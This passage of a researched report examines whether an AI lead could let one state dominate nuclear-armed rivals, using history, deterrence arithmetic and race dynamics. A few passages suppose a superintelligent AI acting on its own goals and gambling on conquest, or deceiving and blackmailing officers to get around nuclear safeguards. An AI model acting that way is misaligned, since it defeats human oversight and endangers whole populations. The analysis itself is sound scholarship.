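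Few of these hegemonies would count as singletons. Kaufman and colleagues classify a system as mainly hierarchical if one state has political and military dominance over most of it. Rome meets that test, even though the Parthian Empire to its east and the German tribes to its north stayed independent. The cases show that a single power can overcome the others within a region, but not that it can go on to remove every possible challenger.

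Coalitions fail partly because each member would like the others to do the fighting. Suppose six states would each gain 10 from stopping an aggressor, joining the coalition reduces a state's gain by 3, and any five are enough to win. If all six join, each ends up with 7. A state that stays out while the other five fight ends up with 10. If two or more stay out for this reason, the coalition is too weak and they all lose. The aggressor can also weaken the coalition by offering one of the states a share of the spoils.

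States next to the aggressor are the most threatened and have the shortest distance to send their armies, so distant states are tempted to leave the resistance to them. Weak states may join the aggressor because their help would make no difference to the other side. States can also try to defend themselves by copying the aggressor's methods, but reforms that strengthen a state usually hurt somebody powerful inside it, who then resists them. Qin's rivals had tried versions of most of its reforms, but by the time the threat was obvious, all of them except Zhao had lost too much to catch up.

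Kaufman and colleagues also stress the extent to which conquest strengthens a state. If revenue from each conquered province funds the next campaign, a small lead grows. If holding a province costs more than it yields, expansion slows on its own. Qin could turn conquered land into taxpaying districts because its rivals had already built administrations it could take over, whereas Napoleon found it much harder to do the same.

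States also seem to react to the kind of power the leader has. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010), a study of five centuries of alliances, found that great powers often combined against the leading land power in Europe but much less often against the leading sea power in the world at large. When naval power was more concentrated, the coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller, and more states allied with it. Levy and Thompson suggest this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want their rivals' territory. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007) found that states in Europe systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony, but not against weaker leaders.

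A country that led in AI could look like a sea power for years, selling services that everyone wanted, and then fairly suddenly gain the means to threaten other governments' survival. Its rivals would be slow to form a coalition against it if they followed the historical pattern, and they might then have very little time to act. That would make an early coalition war less likely and a late, desperate one more likely.

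### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and had by far the largest economy. No state has come closer to being able to found a singleton.

After the Second World War, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, argued that the Western powers should press the Soviet Union to accept an international authority with a monopoly of atomic weapons, and should be ready to fight if it refused. He was proposing a union of states formed under threat, and he thought Stalin would probably give in. The United States did offer international control in 1946, in the Baruch Plan, but without an ultimatum. Russell later denied having supported the threat of war, then admitted it in a BBC interview in 1959.

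*Historical Trends on Preemption* groups Winston Churchill with Russell. They reasoned that the democracies should have fought Hitler before he was ready, and likewise should confront Stalin while only they had the bomb. John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, is supposed to have asked around 1950 why anyone would wait until tomorrow to bomb the Russians.

Preventive war had support in the American armed forces. Gentile, writing on American war planning after 1945, describes the idea as widespread among planners. Leaders were often cryptic about it because it went against a strong American belief that the country should never strike first. By 1950 some were speaking openly. Time's *Background For War* (1950) reports that the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, had suggested considering "a war of aggression for peace". Major General Orvil Anderson had offered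 to destroy the Soviet atomic installations within a week. The Air Force suspended Anderson, and the government disowned Matthews's speech.

By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, and the case for war, as *Time* summarised it, had become that American superiority in atomic weapons would never be greater. In *A Wasting Asset*, an article on American strategy between 1949 and 1954, the historian Marc Trachtenberg found that officials took the shifting nuclear balance very seriously, and that preventive war was a much more respectable idea in those years than people later remembered.

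The government refused partly on moral grounds. NSC-68, the secret policy review of 1950, said many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. It also expressed doubt that an attack would work, and the small arsenal of the late 1940s supports that doubt. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. Each took a team roughly two days to assemble by hand, and only a few dozen bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee reporting to the Joint Chiefs of Staff examined a planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would kill millions of people but would neither defeat the Soviet Union nor stop its army from overrunning Western Europe.

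An ultimatum would have had the same weakness. Stalin knew that his larger army in effect held Western Europe hostage. In June 1948, with the American nuclear monopoly intact, he cut off the land routes to West Berlin. The bomb may have restrained him, since he was careful not to shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city, but it did not stop him from imposing the blockade. Russell's demand that he entrust Soviet security to an authority the West would dominate would have been much harder to accept than leaving Berlin alone.

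American leaders also thought they had more time, as Bas and Coe suggest. In the summer of 1949, intelligence analysts still considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested its first one that August.

The four years of American nuclear monopoly, from 1945 to 1949, are weak evidence that a state with overwhelming power can choose not to use it, though people often cite them as proof. The United States had only a small number of atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had the largest army in Europe. The United States therefore did not have a decisive strategic advantage, and it gave up less by holding back than a state that could disarm all its rivals would.

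Stalin faced a richer rival that had a weapon he lacked, but he did not attack. Two weeks after Hiroshima he ordered a crash programme to build his own bomb. He had good reason to believe he could catch up, and in the meantime he could use his army as a threat. A state that could neither catch up nor retaliate would be in a different position.

### Attacks on weapons programmes

Governments have been more willing to bomb a laboratory than to start a general war. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) analyses such cases statistically, using data from 1941 to 2000. The data pair each state that had a nuclear programme, but no nuclear weapons yet, with the states that might have attacked it. For each pair, they record whether the second state attacked the programme in a given year and whether it seriously considered doing so. Including attacks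 that were only considered matters because a list of actual raids would leave out most of the occasions when leaders weighed the risks and held back.

States have carried out few attacks on nuclear programs. Allied saboteurs and bombers struck the heavy-water plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany's nuclear research. Iran and then Israel bombed Iraq's main reactor, Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr, and the United States and its allies bombed Iraqi sites from 1991. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the other country before, if its foreign policy interests diverged from theirs, and if it was highly autocratic. So fear of a particular government having nuclear weapons seems to matter, as well as the expected shift in the balance of power.

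#### China in the early 1960s

President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be intolerable, and his officials studied ways to prevent it, from air strikes to sabotage. In 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study the following year argued that an attack would only delay the programme, since China could rebuild, and that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change American options in Asia. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later.

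The study's reasoning has held up well. Within eight years an American president visited Beijing. If the United States had attacked, defenders of the attack could have claimed that it averted a danger, and nobody could have proved them wrong.

#### Iraq, 1981 and 2003

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Historians who have since worked with Iraqi sources, notably Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, conclude that the raid led Iraq to pursue a bomb more seriously, although for years people treated it as the model of a successful preventive strike. Before the raid, Iraq was drifting towards the option of building a bomb but had no organised weapons programme. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein started one in secret, with far more people and money, and used uranium enrichment, a different method that was easier to hide. The raid may still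 have delayed an Iraqi bomb, but Iraq gave up the programme only after it lost the 1991 war and inspectors dismantled sites that the bombers had never known about.

Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor had a better result, as Syria did not rebuild. The Syrian programme depended heavily on foreign help and on a single building, and the government kept quiet about the loss.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq was much larger. The Bush administration called its policy preemption, but the threat it described was gathering, not imminent, so the war was preventive. Record (2004) argues that the "war on terrorism" was really a war against proliferation, meant to keep hostile states and groups from getting weapons of mass destruction. Investigators found no such weapons in Iraq, and the country's nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

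This case fits Debs and Monteiro's model well, in which a state may attack because it cannot rule out a secret programme. Iraq had little to show inspectors but could not prove that it was hiding nothing more, and the United States would not accept the uncertainty.

#### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, air defences and senior scientists in June 2025. On 22 June the United States dropped its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, and on the larger plant at Natanz. It hit a third complex at Isfahan with cruise missiles.

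The strikes severely damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but how much time they gained is less certain. American military intelligence initially estimated a delay of a few months, and the Pentagon later said up to two years. Much depends on whether the bombs reached Iran's stock of enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent when the attacks began, enough for roughly ten bombs after further enrichment. After the attacks, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors lost track of the stock.

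On 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign ended, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. They may have had other aims too, but they evidently did not think the first campaign had settled the nuclear question. This seems to support Bas and Coe's warning that a limited attack may have to be repeated. The number of targets hit is a poor measure of what the second war achieved against the nuclear programme. That depends on who controls the enriched uranium, how many engineers and workshops survived, and whether Iran's rulers now want a bomb more than before.

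### How far these cases carry over

The strikes on nuclear programmes are weak evidence of how a great power would treat an equal. Fuhrmann and Kreps studied programmes in states that had not yet built a weapon, and the attackers were usually much stronger than their targets. Israel could expect to survive any Iraqi response to the raid on Osirak, so in the terms of the bargaining models, its expected losses from fighting were low. A state that bombed American or Chinese data centres would be attacking a country that could destroy it.

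The closest case is probably the Soviet Union's confrontation with China in 1969. The two had fought on their border that spring, and China had only a handful of nuclear weapons. Soviet officials asked foreign diplomats how their governments would respond to a strike on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack. This is some evidence, though only from one case, that even a small and vulnerable arsenal makes preventive attack much less attractive.

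The long record of bids for dominance has other limits. Each of Qin's victories made the next one easier, so its 51 wars are not independent tests of whether coalitions work. The record also includes only the attempts. If some rulers gave up on conquest because they expected a coalition to oppose them, the record makes balancing look weaker than it was.

A more basic difference is that nobody in these cases faced a rival whose lead might be permanent. France was a great power again soon after 1815. The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly in four years. Even the Qin dynasty, after conquering its rivals, faced rebellions across its empire in 209 BC and fell three years later, though the Han dynasty then rebuilt the empire. These cases show only how states behaved when they had more reason for hope, so we cannot infer from them how often a nuclear-armed state would choose war over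 subordination that it believed to be permanent.

The last years of the Warring States period come closest to that situation. From 236 BC, Qin set out to annex whole countries instead of taking territory in pieces. Its adviser Li Si expected them to resist fiercely, and several did, calling up women and teenagers as well as men. But Qin had spent heavily on bribes to keep them from allying, and each fought alone.

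## Whether advanced AI could let one state subdue nuclear-armed rivals

A nuclear-armed state can lose every battle and still destroy the victor's cities, whereas Qin's rivals could no longer harm it once it had beaten their armies. To found a singleton by force, a state with advanced AI would have to take away every nuclear-armed rival's ability to retaliate, or leave them all unwilling to use it.

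### The case that it could

Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the idea of a decisive lead in AI back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good reasoned that a machine cleverer than any human could design one cleverer still, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, applies this to rivalry between projects by comparing how long the leader takes to get from roughly human level to superintelligence with how far ahead it is of its nearest competitor. If the transition takes weeks and the lead is six months, the leader finishes before the competitor starts. If the transition takes decades, several projects will be going through it at once.

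A small lead could matter even at a pace between these two. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the usual rate. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, which he puts at twenty to thirty years of technology. The coalition destroyed Iraq's army in a few weeks and lost few of its own soldiers.

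Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". In a passage collected by Amadori and colleagues, he suggests that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every missile an opponent has.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives a more detailed version that relies on cheap hardware instead of exotic inventions. The attacker has to prevent a launch on warning, in which the victim fires before the first warhead lands. It also has to destroy the victim's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and shoot down any surviving missiles. Its leaders must be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that cost has kept such a strike out of reach, since none of the military tasks is physically impossible.

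Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. A defender must then spend ten dollars for every dollar its rival spends on missiles. But AI could do most of the design, testing and paperwork that make weapons expensive, and costs would fall only for the state that leads in AI. If its interceptors cost $100,000 each, that state could stop missiles for a tenth of what its rival spent to build them.

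The leading state could also afford a large fleet of radar satellites to look for the wakes of moving submarines. Laser satellites might find stationary submarines in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. The same radar would locate mobile launchers. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads. Pimpale therefore thinks an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

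Pimpale's figures support a weaker conclusion. Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but a fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold. A tenfold fall would make an interceptor as expensive as a missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys. Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious. At the two rocket companies that Pimpale examines, research and administration account for roughly half to 70 per cent of spending, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three if AI did all of that work for nothing. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper production and components. Some components could become much cheaper. For example, a device that satellites use to measure their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

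### Why a disarming strike is so demanding

Fearon makes the main case against this possibility in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To undo the effects of nuclear weapons, AI would have to make possible either a strike that destroyed all of an enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them, and Fearon expects neither.

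A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the operation against the real enemy. An AI could simulate it many times, but every simulation would rest on assumptions about the enemy's forces that the attacker could confirm only by attacking.

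A simple calculation shows how little room for error there is. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, and the attacker destroys each with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 per cent, and on average three survive. For a 95 per cent chance that none survives, the attacker must destroy each warhead with probability

0.95^(1/300) ≈ 0.9998,

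or about 99.98 per cent. It can afford to miss roughly one warhead in 6,000.

Missile defence makes a disarming strike easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a state with effective defences could strike first without having to destroy every weapon on the ground. If the strike destroys 99 per cent of the rival's warheads and interceptors stop 90 per cent of the rest, each of the original warheads has one chance in a thousand of getting through. The chance that none gets through is then 74 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, the interceptors would have to stop more than 98 per cent of the warheads the rival launched.

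### Correlated failure

The best reply to Fearon is that warheads do not fail independently. Many are kept together on one submarine or in one depot, and the orders to use any of them normally pass through the same command system. An attacker that could block those orders would not need to disable thousands of warheads separately.

Suppose a cyberattack has a 95 per cent chance of disabling every launcher for long enough that the attacker can destroy them all. If the cyberattack fails, the attacker destroys each warhead with probability 0.8. Each warhead's overall chance of destruction is still 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99, but the chance of destroying every warhead is very different.

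| How the 300 warheads are linked | Chance that none survives | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5% | 3 |
| In 30 groups of ten, each of which survives or perishes as a whole | 74% | 3 |
| Through one command system, as described above | 95% | 3 |

Correlation changes the spread of possible outcomes but not the average number of surviving warheads. When the warheads are independent, the attacker almost always suffers some retaliation, but has only about one chance in a thousand of facing ten or more warheads. When they share a command system, the attacker usually suffers no retaliation, but one time in twenty it faces about sixty warheads. A leader who most feared losing the whole country might accept the first gamble and refuse the second, while one who most feared losing any city might do the reverse.

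Patell and Guest cite forthcoming work by Coates on the conditions for a decisive strategic advantage. To have this advantage over a nuclear power, a state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. If harm is proportional to the number of warheads, all three rows of the table are equally bad by this test. Coates concludes that the technical conditions are so demanding that being the only state with powerful AI would probably not provide such an advantage.

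The 95 per cent figure for the cyberattack is also generous. States already keep their nuclear systems largely disconnected from outside networks, and Fearon thinks they would isolate them more rigorously if the threat grew. Even a successful cyberattack would probably disable communications only for a while, so the attacker would still have to find and destroy the weapons before orders got through.

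A small independent reserve does a great deal to restore deterrence. If one submarine's crew can fire without fresh orders, and the attacker has a 70 per cent chance of sinking it, the attacker's chance of a clean success falls from 95 per cent to about 67 per cent. Britain's missile submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. The Soviet Union built the "dead hand", a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

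Other parts of a command system are human. *On the Precipice* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, argues that modernising the American system requires attention to governance as well as new equipment. An AI that could deceive or blackmail the right officers might get around technical safeguards. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in such a world.

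Correlation can hurt the attacker too. All of its missiles might depend on one targeting program that contains an undiscovered error. If there is a 10 per cent chance of an error bad enough to spoil the attack, improving the individual missiles cannot raise the chance of success above 90 per cent. The attacker might also have to disarm several countries. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and if one of them had an independent 95 per cent chance of disarming each of the other eight, it would disarm them all only about two times in three. Some of the eight might be allies that it could leave alone for a time, but a singleton would eventually need their submission also.

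### Finding hidden weapons

To follow hundreds of moving targets, an attacker must combine readings from many sensors and work out which ones come from the same object, a task called sensor fusion. If two satellite passes show ten objects each, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the first set to the second, and if they show twenty each, there are more than two billion billion.

In his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist concludes from results in theoretical computer science that no AI could solve the sensor-fusion problems that a disarming strike poses. The defender can also make these problems harder. A review in *Insight Turkey* describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which combine false signals, radar deception and faked data to exploit an enemy's blind spots.

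Geist's claim is probably too strong. Tracking software can discard implausible matches instead of trying every one, and can usually get close to the right answer. Proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern exact answers in the hardest cases. But an attacker that can miss only one warhead in 6,000 needs a nearly exact answer, and decoys make real cases more like the hardest ones.

Submarines are the most important hidden weapons, and better sensors threaten them most. In a thought experiment from an OpenAI paper on international security, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science would be fifty years past the level once expected when that submarine retired. Faster research might produce a reliable way to detect quiet submarines, or it might show sooner that none exists.

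According to Fearon, a worried state could deploy more decoys, choose its missiles' routes at random, or keep its submarines in a large lake, such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai, where enemy submarines cannot follow. If its enemy had excellent missile defences, it could instead hide bombs on the seabed or smuggle them into the enemy's country. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defence. An AI might be able to find smuggled bombs, but Fearon doubts that an attacker could ever be sure it had found them all.

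### Whether the defender has time

Fearon and Pimpale disagree mainly about whether the defender could respond quickly and cheaply enough. Pimpale accepts that the defender could build more silos, submarines and launchers, but expects each addition to cost more than the leader would spend to counter it. Fearon expects the defender to choose measures that are hard to counter at any price. He also notes that the leader must still manufacture its new weapons, train people to use them and integrate them into its military. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that both sides in a war act unpredictably to avoid being outguessed, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose.

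Pimpale's plan would give the defender a lot of warning, because a leader could hardly launch fleets of radar satellites and tens of thousands of interceptors in secret. A cyberattack would be easier to conceal, but its success would be harder to predict.

In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), an interview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the two researchers take a position close to Fearon's and argue that an attacker would have to gamble on a perfect operation. They allow that very fast AI progress could leave the defender temporarily vulnerable. This is the strongest remaining argument for a decisive advantage, since most of Fearon's countermeasures take months or years to put in place.

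The leader would also have to stay far enough ahead while it built its weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) think very advanced AI might plausibly defeat states that had only today's systems but fail against states whose systems were only slightly less advanced. They also doubt that a developer could keep a large lead secret. People generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, and only level five would protect them from the best-resourced foreign intelligence services.

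A clean disarming strike against a large, dispersed arsenal such as Russia's therefore looks unlikely, even with a considerable lead in AI. Smaller forces are more vulnerable. Britain relies entirely on missile submarines and normally has only one on patrol, so an enemy that could track that submarine would be much closer to being able to disarm Britain.

### Outgrowing a rival that can retaliate

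A state can outgrow its rivals economically without attacking anyone, but wealth alone would not overcome a nuclear deterrent. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to protect it.

The economic and military arguments are stronger together. In the example of the two growing economies, the leader eventually had about fifty times its rival's output. If both then spent the same share of their income on the contest, and an interceptor cost ten times as much as a missile, the leader could still buy five interceptors for each missile its rival bought. A large enough economy makes up for an unfavourable cost ratio, but it wouldn't stop a rival from smuggling a bomb into a port, since that doesn't depend on which side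 spends more.

Forethought sees the spread of technology as the main obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world, and gives a reason to expect that spread to be large. An American AI could supply unlimited expertise, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. The most profitable use of the AI might be to tell German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more in Germany. The United States could forbid such trade, but it would then have to recreate whole supply chains at home. Forethought suggests that this might temporarily cut output to a third, which a government might accept if its economy would soon be doubling every year.

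Secrets might also become easier to keep. A commenter on Forethought's post argues that once AIs do all the sensitive research, no human will know enough to leak it or spy on it. With a head start of years, or perhaps only months, even a small country could then outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo. That is a lot to assume, given that CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI technology if China gets it first, and China would presumably do the same if it were behind. RAND leaves open whether AGI would spread like earlier technologies or let the leader entrench itself permanently.

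Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country that produced 90 per cent of world output claimed 90 per cent of the energy and materials in the solar system, its rivals could never catch up, even if they copied all of its technology. Forethought is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of output could take more than its proportionate share, especially if others foresaw the result. Nuclear-armed states might threaten war over such claims, although they have never had to decide how much they value territory in space.

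CNAS warns against assuming that AGI would automatically bring power. A state that has AGI must find tasks that AGI can do effectively and more cheaply than the alternatives. Two of the five mechanisms CNAS examines, loss of control over the AI and political upheaval, could weaken the country that built it. *The Free World Must Prevail* relies on the military mechanism, the one that nuclear weapons obstruct most directly.

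A country that produced nearly everything might still be unable to attack a few poor states safely. As long as those states could refuse its orders and threaten to destroy its cities, the country would not be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

### What a leader could extort

An attacker that wants to conquer a nuclear power must be nearly sure of escaping retaliation, but a state that wants to coerce one only has to make giving in look better than resisting. Fearon says nuclear weapons turned great-power conflicts from wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins even if it cares less, into auctions. Each side in a nuclear crisis in effect bids by accepting a higher risk of war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent.

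Suppose each side would lose 100 in a nuclear war. The leader demands that its rival give up its armed forces, which the rival values at 60, and the leader would gain 10. Each side will accept a risk of war as long as that risk multiplied by 100 is no more than what it has at stake. The rival will therefore accept a risk of up to 60 per cent and the leader only 10 per cent, so the leader backs down. If the leader instead demands a trade concession worth 10 to itself but only 2 to the rival, the rival gives in.

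A state that can still retaliate can therefore lose many of its less vital interests, such as disputed islands, market access or influence over its neighbours. In Fearon's view, advances in AI weapons could help a state take marginal territory even from a nuclear opponent, depending on how much each side cares about it. The leader could also pursue a large goal through many small demands. Thirty concessions worth 2 each would be as great a loss to the rival as giving up its armed forces. A rival that foresaw this would have reason to treat an early demand as if everything were at stake.

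Imperfect defences would matter more for coercion than for conquest. If new interceptors reduced the leader's expected loss in a war from 100 to 15, it would accept a risk of up to 67 per cent, while the rival would accept at most 60. The leader could then win the auction over disarmament even though it still expected some warheads to land. But the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, and Fearon sees no sign that they have helped it make Kim Jong Un give up his nuclear programme. Kim probably cares more about staying in power than any other government cares about removing him. A ruler who considered disarmament as bad as nuclear war would accept any risk, so no threat could make him disarm.

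The leading state might also use AI to threaten other harm, such as damage to power grids or food supplies. Fearon thinks this would add little, because a nuclear state can answer any serious threat with a nuclear one. AI could even help the weaker side. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A state's threat to retaliate might be more believable if it had handed retaliation over to a machine, because its leaders could not lose their nerve at the last moment.

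Nuclear weapons are much less useful against a leading state that withholds something. A rival could hardly make a credible threat of nuclear war over a refusal to sell it medicines or AI services. If those became essential to prosperity, the leading state could demand inspections or limits on weapons in return. The rival could refuse, but it would fall further behind every year it did.

### Whether a holder would use its advantage

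If a state did gain a decisive advantage, it would still have to decide to use it. Bostrom asks why the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to form a singleton, and identifies several reasons that might not restrain another agent.

People and governments get less from each additional gain, so they rarely stake everything on a gamble. They also act within moral limits and social roles instead of always pursuing the largest expected gain. They know that revolutions often turn out differently from what their leaders promised, so they hesitate to take an unprecedented, irreversible step. Conspirators also have to fear each other, because some of the winners could later push out the rest. A nuclear war to conquer the world would have been appallingly destructive even when only one side had the bomb.

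A superintelligent AI acting on its own goals might value each additional star as much as the first. It might also foresee the consequences more clearly and use copies of itself that shared its aims. Bostrom therefore thinks it would be more likely than a government to take such a gamble. With a large enough technological lead, conquest might do almost no harm. Bostrom imagines a country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button without injuring anyone, or persuade their people to lay down their arms through brilliant propaganda. He is not sure there would be a convincing moral objection if that country meant to set up a fair world government.

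Most of this concerns an AI that makes its own decisions. A government that kept control of its AI would still have human doubts and limited wants. But if AIs loyal to a few leaders could do the work of soldiers and officials, it might no longer need the cooperation of people who shared those doubts. Fear could also push a cautious government to act. In one of Patell and Guest's models, a state that doesn't use its advantage risks letting its rival develop powerful AI and erase the lead.

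Weisiger doubts that military supremacy would bring political control. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger also thinks suspicion of AI propaganda might harden resistance. A singleton could leave other governments in place, though, as long as it could indefinitely stop anyone from building weapons that could threaten it. The strikes on Iran suggest that this is hard for a state that has to rely on bombing raids and human inspectors. It might be much easier for a state with millions of AI analysts and drones over every industrial district.

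## How dangerous the period before consolidation would be

A state with superintelligence would still need months or years to build the interceptors, satellites and drones that might make its rule secure. Until then, it and its rivals could attack each other. Their motives for attacking and their chances of success would change as one of them pulled ahead.

### What would lead a state to attack

Burdette and Demelash assess this danger most directly. In the later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the decision whether to attack preventively depends on four variables: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well each way of preventing it would work, what each would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. Conflict here includes excessive demands that a stronger rival might make without fighting.

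As a rough calculation, a state gains by attacking if the harm it expects to prevent is greater than the harm it expects from retaliation. The harm it expects to prevent is the chance that the strike works, times the chance that the rival would otherwise abuse its new strength, times the harm that abuse would cause.

Suppose a state counts subordination to a rival as a loss of 100, sees an even chance that the rival will impose it, and gives a strike a 30 per cent chance of preventing it. The expected benefit of striking is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15. If the strike also carries a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear war that counts as a loss of 500, the expected harm is 50, so the state holds back. To attack, it would need to be much surer both that the rival would subordinate it and that the strike would work. If those chances were 90 and 70 per cent, the expected benefit would be 63, which exceeds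 the expected harm, and the state would attack.

Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios in which such pressure might lead to war, and judge the probability low in absolute terms. They think war is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first.

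Leaders' beliefs about AI may therefore matter more than what it can do, as Karl Mueller also argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because leaders who understand how powerful AI might become can prepare for it but are also more likely to attack a rival over it. Leaders who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces will think they have time to catch up.

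### Several contenders

While several states are about equally close to AGI, none gains much from attacking another's AI programme. Suppose three states each have a one-in-three chance of reaching AGI first. If one destroys another's programme, its own chance rises to one in two, but so does that of the third state, which has risked nothing. A government that thinks it can still win would rather spend its money on its own programme.

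The United States and China were at roughly this stage in 2026, and the American lead was a matter of months. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the two were racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public conduct to suggest that it is trying to get there first. They warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

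Rivals at this stage can see one another's data centres, power stations and published models. A strike would destroy equipment that the target could replace, and would probably lead the target to treat AI as a matter of survival if it did not already.

A war is more likely to begin over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. China and the United States were at odds over its status long before anyone worried about AGI. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. Such a war could set back American AI by cutting off its chip supply, even if nobody attacked a data centre in the United States.

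### One contender near the threshold

A project becomes a more tempting target as it nears success. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues that the assumptions usually used to justify racing to superintelligence also imply that racing could provoke a war. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. If so, a rival government will regard an American project as a threat to its existence and may risk war to stop it.

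Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this conclusion. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, though the case for racing assumes that it does. The United States might keep its project secret, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. Or the rival might believe it could still win, but that would require a close race, which the United States might lose.

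Some Americans have also told rivals what to expect. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He thought this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's predominance after the Cold War. A Chinese planner could reasonably read that as a forecast of permanent subordination.

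Katzke and Futerman expect a limited attack on the United States, because an all-out one would be suicidal. The attacker might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, gambling that Washington would rather lose its lead than fight a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack preemptive, but by this report's definitions it would be preventive.

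This gamble is the weakest part of their argument. If superintelligence is as decisive as both governments believe, the United States might fight as hard to save its project as China would to stop it. But Washington could more easily tolerate a strike that brought the two countries level than one that put China ahead.

The attacker would also have to know when to act, and satellites can't show whether the AI inside a data centre has begun to improve itself. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war would be especially likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. Without clear evidence of one, politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles off the island,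 and Rendall and colleagues think a government might accept a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

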